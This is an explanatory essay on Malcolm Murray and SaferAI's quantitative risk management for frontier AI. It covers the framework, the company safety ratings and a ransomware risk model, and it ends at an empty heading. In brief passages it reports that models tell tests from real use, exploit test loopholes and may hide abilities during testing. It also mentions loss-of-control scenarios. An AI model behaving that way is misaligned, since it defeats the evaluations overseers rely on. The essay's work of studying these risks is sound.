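# Malcolm Murray on risk management and quantitative risk modelling for frontier AI

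## Who is Malcolm Murray, and what does he think AI companies can learn from other industries?

Malcolm Murray is a risk-management specialist and forecaster, originally from Sweden, who leads research at SaferAI. He studies frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. He argues that the companies building these models should manage the dangers roughly as nuclear operators, airlines and banks manage theirs, by estimating how likely a harm is and how large it would be. These companies mostly measure what a model can do instead.

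SaferAI is a French non-profit that develops methods for measuring and managing the risks of advanced AI. It rates AI companies on their risk management and provides policy advice and assessment tools to governments and developers.

Murray came to AI from corporate risk. He worked at Gartner, the American research and advisory firm, from 2015 to August 2023, according to The Org's *Malcolm Murray*. TRENDS Group's *Malcolm Murray* gives his last post there as chief of research for enterprise risk management and internal audit. He then became a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and joined SaferAI in September 2024. His audit background shows in his AI work. His profile page, GovAI's *Malcolm Murray*, features a paper on having outside reviewers check whether AI companies comply with their own safety policies.

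He is also a "superforecaster". The Good Judgment Project, a research programme led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked volunteers to estimate the probabilities of world events and gave that name to the top 2%. In Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, Murray recounts that he read about the project in a newspaper column, entered its third season and qualified.

### Why a capability is not yet a risk

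Most leading AI companies now have a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. These policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger set safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

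Murray and his colleagues think capability scores stop one step short of measuring risk. Their reason depends on the difference between hazard, harm and risk, words that people often use interchangeably. A hazard is a source of danger, such as a model's skill at hacking. Harm is the damage done. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which Murray wrote with eight others, takes this definition of risk from an international standard for product safety. Murray and his colleagues therefore treat a capability score as a proxy for the hazard, which can be used in a risk estimate but can't replace one.

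An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a model can write working ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Without the model, a criminal gang makes 100 attempts a year, two of which succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. With the model, three succeed, so the model adds $500,000 of expected harm per gang per year. That comes to $5 million if ten gangs use the model and $500 million if a thousand do, but a test of the model's coding skill would return the same score in both cases.

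### What Murray would borrow

In his essay *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), written for the online publication AI Frontiers, Murray calls AI companies' frameworks a good first step but thinks the companies are developing them in isolation. Sometimes this only causes confusion, as when developers rename ordinary risk assessment "red-teaming" or "evaluations". He is more concerned that safety measures can end up out of proportion to the risk, or unrelated to it.

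Murray blames a habit of starting from the technology. Engineers who never write out a full scenario, with people in it, can underestimate the likelihood of an attack because they ignore what a malicious actor stands to gain, or overestimate how much damage will come and how soon because they ignore the friction that slows any change in society. He also rejects the idea that if a model is opaque, the method of managing it must be too.

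Murray thinks no single industry shares all the features of AI risk, so for each feature he draws on the discipline with the most experience of it. AI risk changes fast, because a new model every few months can make old calculations obsolete. For this he looks to finance, where a trading floor can lose millions in seconds. Financial institutions give each type of risk a named owner, and the owners meet regularly as a committee. Murray would have AI companies do the same for risks such as malware, discrimination, unemployment and national security. Banks had risk committees before the 2008 crash, so the practice doesn't guarantee safety, but it costs little, and he wrote in April 2025 that it was not standard in AI.

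Unlike a mining accident, AI risk often involves an adversary, so Murray also borrows from cybersecurity, in particular FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). This framework splits a risk into the quality of the attacker and the quality of the defence so that analysts can measure each. For AI, the analysis would cover the model, the tools around it, its intended and unintended users, the safeguards and the paths to harm. Of his four borrowings, this one is closest to SaferAI's later six-step method for turning test scores into estimates of damage. Touzet and colleagues note that people who apply FAIR often understate the worst outcomes because they assume that the factors are independent and that extreme losses are rarer than they are.

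Murray compares the wide range of AI risks, from harmful images to bioweapons, to the mix of risks a large company faces at once from lawsuits, supply chains and staff. Enterprise risk management, his own field at Gartner, uses two sets of auditors, an independent team inside the organisation and a separate firm outside it, and either may catch what the other misses. He suggests that the outside bodies already testing AI capabilities could also assess a company's risk management as a whole.

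The last difficulty is that much of the harm would fall on people other than the developer, as it would if a terrorist used a model to build a bioweapon. Environmental risk assessors are used to this. They weigh health, ecological and economic damage together, and give different kinds of evidence different weights. This is the least developed of the four proposals, because Murray does not say who would set the weights or how. He also offers no evidence in the essay that any of these practices reduced losses in the industries they came from. His analogies are sensible, but they give little reason for a reader who doubts that AI resembles a bank to reconsider.

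Murray is a superforecaster who sees a great need for forecasting but no point in prediction. He once wrote that "when it comes to AI evolution, prediction seems dead", and he explained the distinction in the Good Judgment interview. He uses "prediction" to mean a confident one-off claim, such as 1950s researchers expecting to solve general intelligence in a summer, or Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. A forecast starts from a base rate, meaning how often such things have happened before, and adjusts it for whatever makes the present case different.

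He has brought the practice into his risk work through Delphi studies, in which experts give estimates, explain their reasons in writing, read each other's reasons and revise their estimates. A superforecaster joined one session to challenge the thinking of specialists in cyber and biological risk.

Murray also writes columns for the website 3 Quarks Daily. In "The Map and the Territory in Frontier AI Risk Management", he mentions having worked on *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, which gives his complaint some wider support. *Open Problems* finds that most risk management standards for AI date from the era of narrow systems, and that emerging safety practice at the frontier often departs from established risk management or may even undermine it. It intentionally offers no solutions. Outside his circle, the think tank CFG makes a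 similar case in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, comparing AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation.

### The nuclear precedent

In the AI Frontiers essay, Murray says that slow-changing industries, such as nuclear power, are probably the wrong place to look for techniques. But his own group at SaferAI relies on nuclear power more than any other precedent.

In their account, American regulators used to argue that even the worst reactor accident would have practically no consequences for the public, because physical barriers would hold the radiation in. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. From then on, regulators had to argue that a severe accident was possible but sufficiently improbable, which required actual probabilities.

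In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, better known by its report number, WASH-1400. The study estimated the frequency of reactor accidents by combining two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one safety system and traces back through the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the event tree's branches. Multiplying the frequency of the initial failure by the probabilities along one path, each conditional on what has already failed, gives the frequency of one complete accident.

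Critics attacked the study fiercely, and in 1979 the commission rejected part of the findings. That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down because of a chain of equipment faults and operator errors. Traditional analysis had struggled to anticipate that sort of accident, but WASH-1400 had pointed towards it by finding that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on. The method regained its standing, and the commission later settled on a benchmark for core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one damaged core per century.

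Aviation regulators set a stricter limit, asking the designers of large aircraft to show that each failure condition that could cause a catastrophe will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based the figure on experience, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with a tenth of those due to aircraft systems. They then divided the rate of system-caused accidents among an assumed hundred ways for those systems to fail catastrophically.

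Three Mile Island vindicated the study's ranking of dangers but left its probabilities about as uncertain as before, because one accident cannot confirm a frequency. Murray's group does not need the probabilities to have been right. They argue that engineers had to write down implicit assumptions to produce even flawed numbers, which gave critics something definite to attack and regulators something to set a limit on. As a precedent for how a field matures, this mostly holds up against Murray's own warning about slow industries. The warning still has some force because Touzet and colleagues also propose adapting fault trees and event trees to AI.

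### Five industries, two kinds of safety

Touzet and colleagues reviewed how five safety-critical industries use risk modelling and sorted the methods into two approaches. In probabilistic analysis, analysts try to cover every credible accident and estimate how likely and how bad each one is. In deterministic analysis, they take a short list of severe events and check whether the system would survive each one, however improbable.

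| Industry | Probabilistic part | Deterministic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Frequency of core damage, then of a radioactive release, then the effects on the public | The plant must withstand a fixed list of severe accidents under worst-case assumptions |
| Civil aviation | Likelihood and severity of hazards, plotted on a matrix | The aircraft must still climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
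| Cybersecurity | Expected yearly loss in money, using FAIR | Severity scores for known vulnerabilities, largely setting aside the chance of an attack |
| Finance | The loss a portfolio should exceed on only, say, 5% of days, and the average loss on those days | Stress tests against fixed scenarios such as a severe recession |
| Submarines | Selective use, for example on fires in new lithium-ion batteries | Verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding |

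All five industries mix the two approaches, but in very different proportions. The US Navy's submarine safety programme refuses to certify a boat based on a probability, since nobody can verify one, while finance relies mostly on probabilities. In several of these industries, national regulators require risk modelling and international bodies write the standards for it.

The paper concludes from this that AI also needs both approaches. It sketches one possible arrangement: developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that society has said in advance it will accept. The sketch builds on SaferAI's own framework, set out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The paper leaves the decision about how much risk to tolerate to democratic debate.

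They go further on the gravest dangers and say that the probability of some harms "must" be zero. That is hard to reconcile with their own survey, in which even the submarine programme promises only "maximum reasonable assurance". The comparison also comes from existing literature, and they claim only that risk modelling is part of the reason these industries became safer.

### The objection from missing records

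The obvious objection is that AI differs from aviation and nuclear power. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure rests on decades of accident statistics, which frontier AI lacks. Nuclear engineers in 1975 had seen few reactor accidents, but they could look up how often a pump or a valve failed. Nobody can do that for a language model, because it has no separately designed parts to test. Developers "grow" it by fitting billions of numbers to data, cannot fully explain the result, and release the next model within months.

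Touzet and colleagues accept nearly all of this and add to it. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to draw up a complete list of accidents it must survive. It may also find ways around a safety rule. Some catastrophes, such as people losing control of an AI system, cannot readily be tested in a trial run. They conclude that deterministic guarantees for AI are out of reach for now, and they want urgent research into systems that engineers could prove safe.

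Murray and his co-authors defend the probabilistic half of risk modelling. When data are scarce, other industries follow a strict procedure to get numerical estimates from specialists, express each estimate as a range, and run thousands of simulations to see how the uncertainties combine. They update the estimates when new evidence arrives. Cybersecurity analysts already model risk despite similar difficulties, since victims hide their losses and attackers adapt to every defence. The authors point out that a numerical estimate can carry a confidence level, which shows decision-makers how uncertain it is, though they do not claim that numbers are more accurate than verbal ratings.

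This reply is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Ransomware existed before AI, so an analyst can start from past attacks and ask what AI changes. Loss of control has no past incidents to start from, so an estimate would rest almost entirely on expert opinion. The authors also concede that their approach may work less well as AI improves, if models learn to hide abilities during testing or if the tests become too easy to distinguish between models.

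### The International AI Safety Report

Murray's most official role is on the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The report reviews the scientific evidence but makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers.

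Murray is not listed as a contributor to the first edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that January, although SaferAI was one of the civil society organisations that reviewed it. He was in the writing group for the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an interim report on capabilities and their implications for risk that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) released in October. He was then one of three chapter leads for the second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The contributor list does not match the leads to chapters, so crediting him with the one on risk management would be a guess. A disclaimer describes the edition as a synthesis of existing research, and its findings belong to the whole group of more than 100 experts.

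Those findings are mixed. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions had begun turning some practices into law, but most risk management was still voluntary. Several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But in November 2025, Bengio (2025) had written in the foreword to the Second Key Update that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

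Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. This is as much a problem for Murray's alternative as for the capability thresholds he criticises, because a risk estimate that starts from a test score will also miss whatever the test missed.

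## What does SaferAI's framework require, and how have AI companies scored?

In February 2025, SaferAI published a complete system in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, whereas Murray proposed ideas to borrow one at a time in his essay that April. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and Henry Papadatos led the paper, and Murray is the last of its six authors. The framework divides a company's duties into four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

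### Finding the risks and setting a limit

A company starts from the dangers researchers have already described. It may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The company then looks for unlisted dangers through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers, some from outside the company, probe the model without a fixed list of harms. The company promises not to suppress what the outside testers find.

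The paper's example of such a discovery is long context, a model's ability to take in very large amounts of text. An assessor who assumes a model can help with a bioweapon only through what it learned in training will overlook users who supply the relevant papers with their questions. Finally, the company writes scenarios that lead step by step from the model's abilities to the damage.

Risk analysis in SaferAI's framework begins with the risk tolerance, which should ideally combine a probability with a severity. If the severity can't be quantified, the framework allows a described scenario with a probability, for example at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The framework calls for regulators to set the tolerance. Until they do, each developer should state its own, after consulting the public, and justify any large departure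 from what other industries tolerate.

SaferAI explains why it starts there in *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, a post about its first company ratings. The post describes a disagreement that SaferAI's staff often encountered. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak because an attack that kills more than a million people is quite likely despite them. The other puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable, since nobody can get it much lower and holding back has risks too. They disagree about both the odds and which odds are tolerable, and no test of the model can settle the second question. A company that picks a capability threshold has already answered that question without disclosing its answer. This is a good argument for stating a limit, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure whether a company is within it.

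### How a test score triggers a safeguard

A company needs measurable indicators to apply its risk tolerance from day to day. A key risk indicator (KRI) is indirect evidence of the level of risk, usually a model's score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) shows whether a safeguard works well enough. The company pairs each KRI threshold with a KCI threshold, so that when a model reaches the first, the company must have a safeguard that meets the second. Any two of the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third.

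The authors give one pair, which they label fictional. The KRI threshold is a score of 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. The KCI threshold is security level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which grades how hard a model is to steal. Together they are supposed to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage under 1% per year. (The sentence in the paper has damage "below $500M", which must be a slip.)

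A company using this pair would test its model repeatedly during training. At a score of 55%, the pair requires no action. At 60%, the company must have level 3 security, and if it can't achieve that, it must halt development until it can. If it wanted a tolerance of 0.5% instead, it would have to require stronger security or apply the requirement at a lower score.

A criminal could also do the damage through an ordinary paid account, without stealing anything, so the company would also need a control indicator for misuse by customers. The framework covers this under deployment measures and suggests counting how many conversations per month get past the model's safeguards. A third category, assurance processes, covers models so capable that tests can no longer show they are harmless, so the developer needs positive evidence that they will not do harm. According to the framework, nobody had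 demonstrated such a process with strong guarantees for language models as of early 2025, and it asks companies for a credible plan to develop one. If companies took the rule about halting development literally, many of them might have to stop once their models became that capable.

The paper gives no support for the figures of 60%, 1% and $500 million. The authors concede that existing methods cannot rigorously show that a safeguard keeps risk below a set tolerance. They suggest asking specialists questions such as which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. In later quantitative work, SaferAI tries to supply such estimates.

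### Early work, and the people who check it

Most of the preparation can happen before the main training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and safety work in the last weeks before a launch is under pressure to meet the release date. Developers can also roughly predict a model's capabilities, and therefore which thresholds it will probably cross, from the computing power they plan to use. That leaves measurement and open-ended red-teaming, which have to happen during training because some dangers, such as a model escaping human control, could arise before it ends.

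Risk treatment means putting the safeguards in place and checking that they keep working. Testers must try as hard as a real attacker would to bring out a model's abilities. They repeat the tests at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set amount. Independent outsiders vet the tests and run their own.

For risk governance, the framework gives each risk an owner in senior management, as at a bank. A chief risk officer advises the owners and challenges their decisions but owns no risks, which avoids a conflict of interest. A committee of the board oversees management. The framework also uses both internal and external auditors, as in enterprise risk management. Internal auditors report to the board's audit committee, not to the managers they examine, and external auditors supply technical knowledge that the internal team may lack. Staff need a way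 to report problems anonymously, since bad news passed up through layers of management tends not to reach the top.

### The ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, using an earlier version of the framework that left out governance. It graded six companies from 0 to 5. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Anthropic came first with a "moderate" 2.2. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", Meta and Mistral were "very weak", and xAI got zero because it had published almost nothing about risk management. All six did worst on risk tolerance. Murray had joined SaferAI the month before the ratings came out, and Anthropic replaced its policy two weeks after.

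SaferAI published its second round of scores on 17 July 2025. It used 65 criteria and a scale from 0 to 100%, and it covered governance. TIME reported that Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and that no company did better than "weak". According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in the first round.

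Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 is equivalent to 44%, so its score appears to have dropped nine percentage points. One cause was that, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic removed its policy's commitments on insider threats (theft or sabotage by its own staff). But SaferAI had also made its method more detailed, and it counted only safety frameworks in 2025, after counting all public documents in 2024. The drop is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had become less careful.

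*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) gives the fullest account of the method. The team scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Murray is second author and the contact for the study. The four parts of SaferAI's framework count equally, and within each part the team weighted the criteria by how important it judged them. A company scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A commitment worded "we will" gets a higher score than one worded "we may". One researcher scored the first three parts, another scored governance, and two more checked the results.

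| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
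| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

No company expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. xAI named a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither gave the probability it would accept. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer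 in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

The bottom row of the table, probably the most useful, gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. That company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, without inventing anything. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that 16 of the 65 best marks came from companies outside the five leading developers, and that a company unlikely to build a dangerous model soon can easily make ambitious promises.

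### Changes since the scoring

xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were at work, and both rewrites cost them marks. In February 2025 xAI had committed itself to outside testing of its safeguards. By August it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had named the councils that oversee its framework and later replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It also dropped a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Neither company explained the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had learned something or was retreating.

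The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains a promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that this time Anthropic published its reasons at length. Version 3.1, released on 2 April, has a section on external review and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

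The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, also grades AI companies. Reviewers for its July 2026 assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). SaferAI had given Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI 50% for pause commitments, the highest mark any company received, so the marks for the first three are probably now too generous.

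### What the scores show about conduct

SaferAI uses its own criteria to grade what companies have written. Google DeepMind told TIME in July 2025 that the reports did not take all of its safety efforts into account. Campos agreed that Google does some good safety research but said it scored low because its policies contain few solid commitments. He also called Google's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure".

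Stelling and colleagues concede most of the objection. A company may do more than it publishes, or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. Companies also get credit for having a process regardless of its quality, so a company can earn full marks for setting a capability threshold that is far too high to catch anything dangerous. Stelling and colleagues respond that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

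That defence works for a regulator or an investor who has only the document to go on. But a score for a policy document, like the capability scores that Murray criticises, is only a proxy and does not measure safety itself.

The percentages also measure companies against an ideal that none had agreed to meet. The authors call their benchmark aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean it is a third of the way to being safe. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. G42 therefore had advice from the people who designed the benchmark, though that does not prove its score wrong.

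The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers a wider range of behaviour than SaferAI's ratings, including present-day harms and information sharing. Like SaferAI, it ranks Anthropic first, with a C+, and OpenAI second, with a C. But it places Google DeepMind well above Meta, at C against D+, whereas SaferAI had Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues seem right to attribute such differences to their own exclusive focus on written commitments.

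### Letting outsiders check

Murray also co-wrote *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that an independent firm assess whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews by May 2025. Most of the paper's fourteen authors come from research institutes.

The authors expect companies to comply more closely when they know a reviewer is coming, citing research on employees who anticipate an audit. Reviews would also reassure competitors. Some developers define acceptable risk by comparison with what rivals have released, so evidence that a rival is keeping its promises might reduce the pressure to cut corners.

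The main drawback is the security risk, because a reviewer sees secrets that a thief would want. The paper describes an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One. The authors suggest precautions that other sensitive industries use, such as logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping documents in a guarded room.

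Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for an outside review. In the least demanding version, one of the four big accounting firms reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company only has to announce that a review took place. Outsiders would learn very little from this, since the reviewer sees hardly anything that SaferAI could not have read. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical specialists inspect internal systems every 12 months against a detailed list of controls. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

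Even the thorough version covers only whether a company complies with its framework, and the authors leave the framework's adequacy to a different kind of review. Much of the wording is discretionary, so if a company has written that it "may" pause, a reviewer will find it compliant whether or not it does. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has the same problem. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines also give companies a reason to make their commitments vague.

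### The European code, and what nobody has worked out

The European Union has specified more of the content. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

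The Code requires signatories to build scenarios for each systemic risk, model them with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either as numbers or as verbal ratings. Signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk in advance, explain why those tiers are acceptable, and hold back a model if its risk is unacceptable under them. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template based mainly on the Code, with separate sections for identifying risks, analysing them and determining whether they are acceptable.

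This closely resembles SaferAI's framework, but one large difference is that the Code has companies define their tiers by model capabilities and makes risk estimates an optional addition. It also sets no acceptable level of risk. A company can therefore sign the Code and keep using capability thresholds to state its risk tolerance, the practice SaferAI set out to replace.

With Ziosi and 26 others, Murray and Papadatos wrote a February 2026 paper listing problems the field has yet to solve. One is how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates meaningfully to harm. Another is how to weigh competing aims, for instance in deciding whether to release a model, when uncertainty is high and many of the effects are hard to measure. Ziosi and colleagues class both as points where frontier AI challenges traditional risk management, rather than as simple failures to apply it.

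They also ask how to track total risk when companies use different measures, including marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what is already available. Suppose each new model adds 2% to the existing risk, and each developer considers 2% negligible. After ten releases the risk is about 22% higher, although no developer has broken a rule. The frameworks that SaferAI scored for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all had comparative clauses of this kind.

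SaferAI's framework thus begins with a step that two of its authors now describe as unsolved. Stelling and colleagues similarly distinguish between low scores on governance and low scores on risk analysis. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so a low governance score probably reflects a company's choice not to adopt them. A low risk analysis score may instead reflect a lack of existing methods. For example, a company can fairly say that nobody knows how to derive a safeguard from a 1% risk tolerance.

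## How does the method turn a benchmark score into an estimate of harm?

SaferAI has tried to fill part of that gap with a procedure for calculating how much harm a model of a given ability would add. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the procedure into six steps: choose scenarios, split each one into factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI ability, estimate how AI changes each factor, and combine the estimates. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the steps to nine kinds of cyberattack. The field hasn't settled on this procedure or any other, and Ziosi and colleagues list how to feed capability tests into risk models as another open problem.

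### Scenarios and factors

A risk scenario specifies who attacks, whom they attack and how. The team classifies attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, from hobbyists to the most capable states. It takes targets from government lists of critical sectors and types of attack from data on real incidents. Crossing such lists gives 560 combinations, far too many to model. The team therefore drops rare or implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site, along with near-duplicates and cases where AI would hardly help. Four cybersecurity experts helped the team choose nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Two kinds of attack appear twice, once against a small target and once against a large one, to see whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims.

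Each scenario then becomes a risk model with four factors:

**expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success**

The team estimates actors and attempts separately because AI could draw in new criminals or let existing ones attack more often. The four factors multiply, so if AI raised each by 20%, the expected harm would roughly double.

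The probability of success needs the most work. The team breaks it into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, and includes a stage only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack. An attack therefore succeeds only if every stage does:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stages 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". In the ransomware model described below, for example, attackers who already have administrator rights have a 90% chance of collecting the victim's files. An expert who forgot this condition would give a much lower figure and count the difficulty of getting those rights twice.

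Sometimes an attacker has two ways to complete a stage and can try both. If A and B are independent, then:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B)

If two independent routes have a 30% and a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 44%. Adding them would give 50%, which double-counts the 6% of cases in which both work. If the attacker has to commit to one route, the team uses a different rule.

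The modellers have to judge how finely to split a scenario. Experts find a narrow question easier to answer, and a narrow factor is easier to match to a benchmark. But if ten experts each imagine a different way through a stage, their combined answers may not describe any real attack. A broad question also lets experts include routes the modellers missed. The team stops splitting a stage when data exist on how often attackers succeed at it but not on how they do so.

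### The risk without AI

In the third step, the team gives every factor a value for attackers who get no meaningful help from AI. It takes these values from crime statistics, security firms' reports and past cases, which mostly date from before criminals used AI widely. The published example covers ransomware gangs of about ten people who steal and lock the data of firms with 75 to 250 employees, then demand a ransom.

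| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network (initial access) | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running the gang's own code (execution) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights (privilege escalation) | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding the valuable systems (discovery) | 70% | 85% | 95% |
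| Spreading to other machines (lateral movement) | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathering the firm's files (collection) | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Directing the attack from outside (command and control) | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the files out (exfiltration) | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Locking the firm's data (impact) | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Average ransom per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

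The nine percentages in the middle column multiply to 6.4%. The team puts two preparatory stages at 100%, so they don't affect the product. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would succeed about 128 times a year. Each success costs the victim $815,000 on average. Murray and colleagues round this to $0.8 million, which gives a total of about $102 million a year. The average ransom is low because the team assumes that only 30% of victims pay, at a mean of $550,000.

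Some of these inputs come from long chains of guesses. To get the figure of ten gangs, the team starts with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services and assumes that about 200 are groups of the right size. It then assumes that 40% of those groups attack firms this large, that 40% of those use both forms of extortion, and that 29% of those get in by the route the scenario specifies.

The team estimated the number of attempts a gang makes each year in three ways. The estimate was 150 based on the gang's working hours, 350 based on its past successes, and 400 based on the income it needs to stay together. The team chose 200, trusting the first estimate most. The other two assume that about 10% of attacks succeed. Using the model's own success rate of 6.4% would raise them to roughly 550 and 625, above the top of the published range.

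The authors check the result against outside data. Their figures imply that the ten gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If every ransomware criminal earned at that rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, reported for 2024. This gives some support to the ransom estimate, but the check doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the harm in the model.

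A cybersecurity expert reviews each baseline. To test whether this review catches errors, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three. One change had raised the chance of success at the execution stage from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60% instead. The test was sensible, but it involved only one reviewer, and he knew to look for mistakes. He also described two of the inflated figures as only a little high.

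### From a benchmark task to a new estimate

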